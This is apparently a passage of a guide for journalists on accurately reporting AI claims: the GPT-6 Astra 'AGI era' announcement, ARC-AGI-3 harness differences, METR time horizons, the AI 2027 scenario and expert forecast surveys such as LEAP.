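One study, *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), does connect the media with public views of AGI in particular. It examined people's exposure to news and to entertainment about AI, starting from cultivation theory, which holds that people who consume a lot of media gradually come to see the world as the media portray it. Researchers distinguish first-order effects, which change people's estimates of facts, such as how common crime is, from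 second-order effects, which change their attitudes, such as how far they trust strangers. Lim and colleagues applied both to AI and describe the cognitive and emotional pathways of news and entertainment as diverging.

These studies can show that exposure and outlook are correlated, but not that one causes the other. People who already expect AGI soon may seek out more news about it. A third factor, such as working in the software industry, could also lead people to both read AI news and expect rapid progress. Following the same people over time would help, because it can show which came first. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* moved toward this by examining whether exposure to articles about ChatGPT was associated with later changes in public awareness and opinion.

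National trends are even harder to interpret. CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that the share who trusted AI rose from 26 per cent in 2025 to 30 per cent in 2026, while news coverage became more negative. Sanchis suggests that people now judge AI more by using it than by reading about it. Her explanation is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that the public absorbs the tone of the news. But trust might have risen faster if coverage had been more favourable.

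An experiment can establish cause because the researcher decides at random who sees what. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups saw five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

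Hoes and Gilardi tested a central argument of the critics in the second camp, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. In their experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

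The first of these results gives some support to Weiss-Blatt and others who object to frightening coverage, since a few headlines increased people's fear. But even participants who had just read about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation or job losses than to wipe out humanity. They answered in the first half of 2024, and public opinion may have changed since then, as leading AI researchers have discussed the odds of extinction on the evening news.

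The experiments also measured only part of what the critics mean by distraction. Someone who reads five headlines in a survey can worry about extinction and discrimination at once, but an editor with two reporters on the AI beat has to choose which story they work on, and a legislature has time for only a few bills. Kayser-Bril's main example was a European Commission president rather than a newspaper reader. To find out whether coverage of extinction crowds out other subjects, researchers could check whether newsrooms published fewer investigations of present harms in the weeks when extinction dominated the news.

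## Reporting a claim that AGI has arrived

A contributor to Nieman Lab's predictions for 2026 expected that an executive from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta would soon present benchmark scores on stage and claim to have achieved AGI. The contributor feared that the news media would "not be ready for this moment", according to the extracts in Briefly's *A tech company will claim to have achieved AGI*. The article advised reporters to examine benchmarks and explain them to readers, because AI companies design some of the tests and may skew the results.

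On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" in a closed press briefing. Some reporters were ready, but others reported a hedged personal opinion as a company announcement, and many repeated a comparison of benchmark scores from two different kinds of test.

### What Brockman said

Brockman made several statements that day, some much stronger than others. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that he thought people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". He was firmer about his own opinion, saying "I think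 we're there", but he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified for them, Constantin wrote, citing the Washington Post.

Someone at the briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman did not say yes, but replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, was more cautious still. It describes the model as the world's most intelligent but never calls it AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said the AGI era had begun but was unsure whether the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He was describing a general impression of progress rather than a test result, which would have applied to a particular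 model.

In an episode of the podcast Sources that was already out on launch day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term." Siegler noticed that Altman, like Brockman, suggested that people would one day look back on this period as the arrival of AGI. Still, a reporter who wrote "OpenAI says AGI is here" was attributing to the company a view that Brockman, its president, held personally and that Altman had expressed using a term he considered irrelevant.

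An accurate summary fits in two sentences: "OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believes AGI has arrived. He gave no definition or test, and the company has not formally declared it."

### How the claim changed in the retelling

Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, came closest to that summary. He told readers of Android Authority, a site about phones, that OpenAI wasn't officially calling Astra AGI but that its president thought it was. Fried made the same distinction in her article, but her page title, which search engines usually display, attributed the claim to OpenAI, which "says it may represent AGI".

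Other outlets attributed a position to OpenAI itself. Franzen wrote that OpenAI said Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the company said Astra "meaningfully approximates" it. The two descriptions conflict, since something that approximates AGI has not quite reached it. Neither phrase appears in OpenAI's launch post, though Franzen had received other launch materials in advance and may have taken his wording from them.

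Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* expressed no doubt and said that, according to OpenAI, Astra "marks the arrival of AGI". Kagi News (2026), which publishes computer-written summaries of other outlets' stories, went furthest. Three days after the launch, it said OpenAI had announced that Astra "had crossed the threshold" of AGI, and it added the economic definition from OpenAI's charter.

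Attributing a president's words to his company is defensible, especially when he says them at its official briefing. But here he had a direct chance to speak for OpenAI and didn't take it. Dropping the word "might" was a worse mistake, because it turned a guess about how people will see 2026 into a report of something that had happened.

Adding the charter's definition did the most damage, because readers of the Kagi summary would reasonably conclude that OpenAI had claimed Astra could do most paid work better than people can. Brockman's reported remarks do not contain that very strong claim about the economy. Constantin attached a different OpenAI definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", so her readers and Kagi's got different claims from the same briefing. A reporter who wants to include a definition can write that OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms and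 that Brockman did not say whether he was using that definition.

Siegler predicted that every headline would be "Welcome to the AGI era", and VentureBeat and Axios used the line. Limited space is a poor excuse for misstating the claim in a headline, since "OpenAI president says he thinks AGI is here" is shorter than "OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra marks the arrival of AGI".

### The contract clause that gave the word a price

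A year earlier, Brockman's remark might have started a legal dispute. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have limited Microsoft's rights to the technology and ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to it.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he did not expect anyone to reach AGI as the contract defined it any time soon. He dismissed any self-declared claim to have reached AGI as "benchmark hacking", Gizmodo reported. Nadella had money at stake, so his scepticism was no more neutral than an announcement from OpenAI would have been.

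The clause lasted until spring 2026. On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, were unchanged. Two months later they agreed to new terms, set out in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

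The announcement did not mention AGI in that passage, so readers had to work out what the phrase meant. On the day of the announcement, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) compared the February and April statements and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, though he added "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that covers the company, reached the same conclusion, and Brockman's answer in September confirmed it.

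If OpenAI's president, Brockman, had welcomed reporters to the AGI era in January, they would have needed to ask Microsoft whether it agreed. Microsoft had the lawyers and the motive to demand evidence. By September, no partner stood to lose money if he said AGI had arrived, so nobody inside the deal had a reason to challenge him.

Removing the clause also makes the claim less suspicious in one respect, because OpenAI could no longer use the claim to escape payments. But the company still had something to gain. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* pointed out that Astra arrived ahead of a planned stock market listing, when investors would decide what OpenAI was worth. Jensen Huang wrote on social media a few days later that "AGI has arrived", and his company, Nvidia, sells OpenAI many of its chips. A story about either man's statement should mention these interests and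 then examine the evidence for the statement.

### Which definition and which test

A reporter at the briefing could have started by asking Brockman which definition he meant. AGI Society found that neither he nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI has used at least two definitions, which require different evidence.

Under the charter's economic definition, the evidence should come from paid work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for such work. The omission is an obvious thing for reporters to ask about, though it does not prove that Astra did badly on the benchmark. OpenAI did publish some results on office work. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench,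 where the previous model had scored 18.1. Those are big improvements, but neither score shows that Astra outperforms people at most jobs. The AutomationBench score also does not mean that Astra can do 41 per cent of jobs, because a benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of the economy.

OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" is harder to test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age which humans the phrase refers to, what the AI is supposed to do better than them, and which tools it may use. Reporters can ask OpenAI the same questions.

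Reporters could also have asked Brockman whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was AGI too, which would have forced him to say what he thought set Astra apart. In OpenAI's own table of results, Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Its predecessor scored 60.9 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Fable 5.1 also led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, by 65.0 to 57.2 per cent. Astra was ahead on the hardest mathematics and on several kinds of computer work. But if broad ability made Astra AGI, there was a similar case for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier without announcing a new era.

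The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, including Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether machines can do people's jobs. The society concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

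The comparison also includes a test that Gary Marcus, a critic, and Miles Brundage, a more optimistic researcher, agreed on in advance. They chose ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence that a system was general. Such a test is useful to reporters because neither side can move the threshold after seeing the results.

The society warned against crediting one model with another's results. OpenAI disclosed its proposed Navier–Stokes proof within days of the AGI claim, which made the two easy to connect. But the proof came from a stronger internal model, so it was good evidence about OpenAI's research and weaker evidence about the product customers could buy.

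### One model, two scores

The score most often cited with the AGI claim was 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation designed to measure how efficiently AI learns something new. A model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan its moves. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public on the games and says people can solve all of them.

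On launch day, ARC Prize published two very different scores for Astra together in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both came from the same model, but the foundation changed the "harness", the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use.

A game takes many separate requests to the model. The foundation's standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each request and keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features built by OpenAI to keep the private reasoning between requests and to condense the earlier part of a conversation when the conversation gets too long.

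| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| What Astra keeps between requests | Its own written notes | Its private reasoning, with older material condensed |
| Best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Reasoning effort at best score | Maximum | High |
| Cost of that run | $26,098 | $18,817 |
| Score with reasoning effort set to "none" | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The last row shows how much the harness mattered. Astra did far better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the standard harness at the highest.

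Both scores are correct. The standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions, so it is better for comparing models. The adapter comes closer to what a customer can get, since it uses documented features that any developer can switch on. It may also allow a fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. But the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which Astra did not do.

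The comparison with the previous model was misleading. OpenAI's table put Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which looks like a thirteenfold improvement in two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explained that Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement. A footnote in OpenAI's post disclosed that Astra had used the company's own harness. OpenAI knew how much this mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) about the same two settings.

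The Next Web admitted that its launch story had printed the mismatched comparison. This was a good correction because the outlet told readers which figures were not comparable and supplied the right pair. But it overstated the role of the 99.9 per cent score by saying OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of" it, since Brockman had also stressed Astra's ability to operate a computer.

Reporters on deadline could have avoided the mistake. Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline of a launch-day article for the trade magazine R&D World.

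Comparisons with people need the same care. OpenAI's post quoted Greg Kamradt of the foundation as saying that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". The evidence came from a run with the adapter on that one benchmark, in which Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels. The foundation's own article added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", which the quotation in OpenAI's post left out. TechRepublic compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 48 per cent for an average human tester. An average player can do poorly even if some people can solve each game, so the 48 per cent figure doesn't contradict the finding that people can solve every game, though readers who see both might think it does.

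Nvidia had already shown how far a harness could raise a score. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent by itself and 100 per cent with the memory and tools that Nvidia built around it. If a near-perfect score proved AGI, Nvidia would have achieved it first, with a model that Anthropic had released in July. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the benchmark measures a specific part of intelligence, and he doubted that any single test could ever settle the matter.

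### Scores that change after publication

Even a careful reporter could have published numbers that OpenAI later changed. Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of the launch post and found that five figures had changed, according to The Next Web. The post listed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test as 4.2 per cent, then 2 per cent, then 4.2 per cent again. It listed Claude Fable 5.1's score on a mathematics benchmark as 87.8 per cent, then 78 per cent, then 83 per cent.

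OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical and described what they call "benchmaxxing", in which a company repeats a test under different conditions until the number improves. Reporters can't tell from the changes alone which explanation is right, and some of the changes also favoured Anthropic.

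The embargoed draft that OpenAI sent to reporters gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent. The foundation's table lists that score for the adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, and 99.9 for the run at high effort. OpenAI probably switched to the better run, which would fit its stated policy of publishing the highest score at any effort setting. The difference is small here, but the policy matters on tests where scores vary widely between settings.

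Reporters who work from embargoed material should check each number again when the public version appears and save a dated copy of the page. Chen suggested a norm that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Newsrooms already expect this of themselves when they correct a story.

### What a time horizon means

METR's time horizons attract so much attention because a percentage on a benchmark is hard to relate to ordinary work. In their November 2026 report for METR, Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. Headline writers can easily misinterpret this figure, because a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system works.

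METR first measures how long skilled people take to complete each task, then has the models attempt the same tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the next step, which is to fit a curve relating a model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the result is 1 ÷ 2, or 50 per cent. If k is 1 and h is 27 hours, the model would complete 90 per cent of tasks that take a skilled person three hours and 20 per cent of tasks that take 108 hours.

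A reporter could correctly write, "On METR's mostly software tasks, the best public AI models have about an even chance of completing work that takes a skilled person 27 hours." If there is room, the reporter should add that the tasks have answers that can be checked.

The 27 hours is how long a person takes to do the task. A common misreading is "AI can now work by itself for 27 hours," but a model might finish the same task in much less time, and another might run for days and fail.

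The horizon also does not support the claim that "AI can now do three days of an employee's work." Most jobs require better than an even chance of success, and most are not made up of software tasks with clear answers. In Epoch AI's office tests that same month, no model met the standard expected of an employee. The horizon also does not measure how much faster people work with AI. METR (2026) explains in its notes on the method's limits that a researcher would also have to measure the time people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its output.

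METR also publishes a time horizon at 80 per cent success, which some reporters may prefer because it sounds closer to what an employer would need. It comes from the same fitted curve, so it is not a separate measurement. Improving on the hardest tasks can even lower a model's 80 per cent figure, because it flattens the curve.

### How fast a figure goes stale

METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months makes it possible to work out how quickly a published figure falls behind:

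new horizon = old horizon × 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Time since publication | Growth | A horizon of 27 hours would become |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2 times | 54 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | about 270 hours |

At this rate, the figure is 10 per cent too low after about two weeks. A magazine printed three months after it is written would publish a figure little more than half the current one. An explainer that a newsroom updates once a year could be wrong by a factor of ten.

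The table shows how quickly a number may become outdated and is not a forecast. Progress comes in jumps when companies release new models, and the trend may slow or speed up. The estimated trend also depends on the tasks. METR (2026) changed its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89 when it revised its task set in January. At 89 days, a 27-hour horizon would grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of tenfold. A 270-hour task would take a skilled person almost seven working weeks, so measuring human times for enough such tasks would be slow and expensive.

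The January revision also changed the scores of old models. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview with a METR researcher, used the example of Claude Opus 4.5. The new tasks raised the same model's time horizon by 11 per cent, from 4 hours and 50 minutes to about 5 hours and 20 minutes. The time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Reporters should therefore compare horizons from the same version of METR's tests where they can. By November, the highest public time horizon was about five times that of Opus 4.5 on either version.

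Benchmark scores cannot rise above 100 per cent, so once the best models get close, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent in July, and Astra was close to the maximum in September with the adapter. By mid-November, less than three months later, ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at between 97 and 100 per cent, so the score that had helped OpenAI launch the "AGI era" no longer set Astra apart.

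Harder tests have lasted only a little longer. Humanity's Last Exam came out in early 2025 to replace easier tests on which models were already scoring near the maximum. The best model at the time scored 13.4 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7 per cent, Understanding AI reported. OpenAI's September table listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0 per cent, but with tools. That makes its score hard to compare with the earlier two, so a reporter should not plot all three on one line of a chart.

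Statements about what AI cannot do become outdated too. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI to solve an unfamiliar game. Astra proved this wrong within months. A reporter who had written "AI needs far more practice than a person to learn a new game" would have had to correct the article, but "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, using the standard harness" is still true.

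## Reporting forecasts and disagreement among experts

Nobody can yet check a claim about AI in 2035 the way a reporter can check a claim about a released model against test results. Informed people disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and what will follow. Reporters can describe this disagreement accurately if they first work out what kind of statement each person has made.

### Forecasts, scenarios, targets and warnings

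A forecast gives a date or a probability for an event that other people could recognise. The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous mathematics questions, so the event happened about a year after the report came out.

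A scenario tells one detailed story about the future. The best-known in AI is "AI 2027", which former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. A scenario's writers may think its general direction is likely but still expect most of the details to be wrong.

A company's target is what it is trying to do, not a forecast that it will succeed. OpenAI's charter, for example, commits it to attempt to build AGI. Companies also make forecasts, sometimes without giving a probability. Anthropic has said it expects extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks what probability the company attaches to this, because a phrase such as "we expect" suggests more than 50 per cent but Anthropic's other statements leave the number unclear. The article predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly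 wrong by the middle of 2027. A reporter who hears "we expect" from an executive can ask for a percentage.

A warning describes what may go wrong unless somebody acts. The statement about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2023 was a warning and gave no probability, whereas Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent was a forecast. If governments act on a warning and no disaster follows, the warning may still have been right.

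### How the press reported "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a story in which AI learns to do its developers' coding and research and becomes superintelligent within months. It has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity in 2030 and another in which people keep control.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) how he and his co-authors wrote the story. On large matters, such as whether governments would get involved, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the story's AI systems particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving the goals they chose a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

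A detailed story is a poor forecast because every step must happen for the whole story to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent.

Some reporters nevertheless treated the whole scenario as a prediction. Inc. magazine's *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) said that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". The date is wrong, and the description leaves out the ending in which humanity survives. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) said the scenario "predicted" that uncontrolled development would end in humanity's destruction. The Guardian's story, which ran in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of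 humanity*, more carefully used "envisions". But it opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". He had in fact changed his estimate of how soon AI would be able to code autonomously.

The authors replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, as their group is called, said that articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere had made "substantial errors". The main one was to compare the year the authors had originally thought most likely with a newer median, the year by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening. An invented forecast shows how far apart those two years can be:

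| Year AI arrives | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | After 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 45% |

The forecaster's most likely single year is 2027, but the median is 2030, because that is when the cumulative probability first passes half. A reporter who took 2027 from an old interview and 2030 from a new one would report a three-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

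Several newspapers also mistook the dates on the group's website for Kokotajlo's, although the group had explained in a note there that they came from Lifland's assumptions. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not shown its earlier medians prominently, and it changed the site to display Kokotajlo's dates. The title *AI 2027* was also bound to mislead people who read nothing else, though the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

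Kokotajlo had moved his estimate later, so the delay was a legitimate story. But later in 2026 the group's estimates moved slightly earlier again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which judged that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At that pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would happen between about July 2027 and February 2028. Newspapers that covered the delay should have covered this update too, because their readers may still think the forecast is moving further away.

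### What "2050" means

Surveys of experts produce numbers that look simpler than a scenario, but reporters can misstate them just as badly. On 2 June 2026 the institute published the results of its latest LEAP survey, which it had carried out in April and May. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

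- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The comparison is with how people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute asked panellists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 per cent. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming it does so before 2100. On that assumption, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 per cent chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

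To drop that assumption, a reporter can multiply each probability by 0.8:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Allowing for the chance that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The right-hand column is approximate, because multiplying one group median by another doesn't give exactly what the median expert would have answered. Still, it shows that experts thought AGI was somewhat less likely than not by 2050. Without the assumption, the year when the odds reach 50% is closer to 2057.

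An accurate sentence would be, "In a survey in spring 2026, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that affordable AI would outperform most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work before 2100 and, if so, an even chance of it by 2050." It is long, and a reporter could split it in two. These shorter versions would be wrong:

- "AGI will arrive in 2050, experts predict." This turns the middle of a wide range into an appointment and leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not come this century.
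- "AGI is at least two decades away, say experts." The same experts gave it roughly a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039.
- "80 per cent of experts expect AGI this century." The figure is the probability that the median expert gave. The share of experts who expect AGI could be higher or lower.

A reporter who copied the institute's own words could still have made these mistakes. The heading above the results gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but leaves out the condition. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile. A reporter should ask the institute which wording the panellists saw.

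### Spread and wording

A median does not measure how much people disagree. A panel's median would be 2050 if every member chose 2050, and also if their answers ran evenly from 2030 to 2070. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. The years 2039 and 2065 describe a typical expert's uncertainty, so a reporter who wants to show how far experts differ also needs the range of their individual answers.

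Headlines often report only one end of the range of forecasts. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* covered an analysis in which predictions varied wildly and scientists generally expected AGI before 2040. The headline is literally true, but "could" and "as early as" would make almost any date true. "Most forecasts of AGI fall before 2040, but they vary widely" would have been more informative.

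The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report a large survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about machines that could fully automate every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. Depending on which date a reporter quotes, the same researchers can seem to expect full automation soon or in the distant future. The share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction also varied with the wording, from 38 to 51 per cent.

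The answers a survey offers matter too. In an early LEAP survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later pick each description as the best match. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that even the slow version was nearly AGI, so people who expected less had no option that matched their view.

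The institute also misdescribed the results of that question. Suppose a panellist is certain that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and 70 per cent will choose "slow". She answers 30 per cent for "rapid", but she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Her 30 per cent is a guess about how people will vote, so it cannot be used as the probability of rapid progress. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

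Reporters who only have time to read a summary depend on its writer to represent the full report accurately. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complained that an institute's blog post about when AI would beat a forecasting benchmark lacked the nuance of the full report, and that "bullish" was the wrong word for superforecasters' views. Good Judgment sells the work of human forecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its complaint by comparing the post with the report.

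### What insiders know

People who work at AI companies expect much faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups for Anthropic in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5 per cent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current job by then.

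The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The two groups disagreed mostly about how quickly AI would improve and how much time it would save.

Staff have some good reasons for their expectations. They use AI more intensively than almost anyone else, and they may see models before the public does. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company was producing more code per person, and output rose as individual employees adopted new tools. Among people who used AI at work, 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff and 26 per cent of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

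That experience may not carry over to other workplaces, because Anthropic has rebuilt its work around AI and AI is unusually well suited to writing software. Even if an engineer there is right about programming in 2030, their forecast for hospitals may be wrong.

Money and selection may also push the staff's answers upwards. Many employees own shares that will be worth more if AI becomes as powerful as they expect. People who think AI will soon change everything are also more likely to apply to Anthropic, and those who come to doubt it are more likely to leave. This selection alone would make expectations among staff unusually high, so agreement among 91 per cent of them is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had joined for other reasons.

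The survey's methods make the gap less exact than it looks. Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a detailed Korean summary, that the 10,980 US adults came from an opt-in online panel and that the polling company weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal, unweighted poll. Only the public could answer "don't know". Depending on the question, 12 to 21 per cent did, and the researchers excluded them. Including them would have lowered the 39 per cent figure to between 31 and 34 per cent. When the pollsters repeated the question with a new sample in September, the figure had risen to 44 per cent. These differences are all much too small to close a gap of about 50 points.

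Reporters should also distinguish the survey's answers from the figures researchers calculated from them. The researchers put each person's expectations into Anthropic's economic model, which gave median American economic growth in 2030 of 5.4 per cent based on the public's answers and 17.1 per cent based on those of Anthropic staff. It would be wrong to write "Anthropic staff predict 17 per cent growth", because the model produced that figure. Anthropic says its employees' answers are not the company's official forecast.

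The insiders may be biased and still be right. A month after the survey was published, an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result comparable in importance to Nobel Prize-winning work. A reporter can test insiders' expectations by asking people who see similar evidence and have less to gain, such as former employees without shares and outside evaluators with access to the company's systems.

### Choosing whom to quote

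Reporters commonly quote one person from each side. This suits disputes about values, but it creates false balance where the evidence is lopsided. It also works badly for the date of AGI, because there are far more than two positions. An article could set Anthropic's expectation for early 2027 against a critic who thinks AGI is impossible, without telling readers that the median expert agrees with neither.

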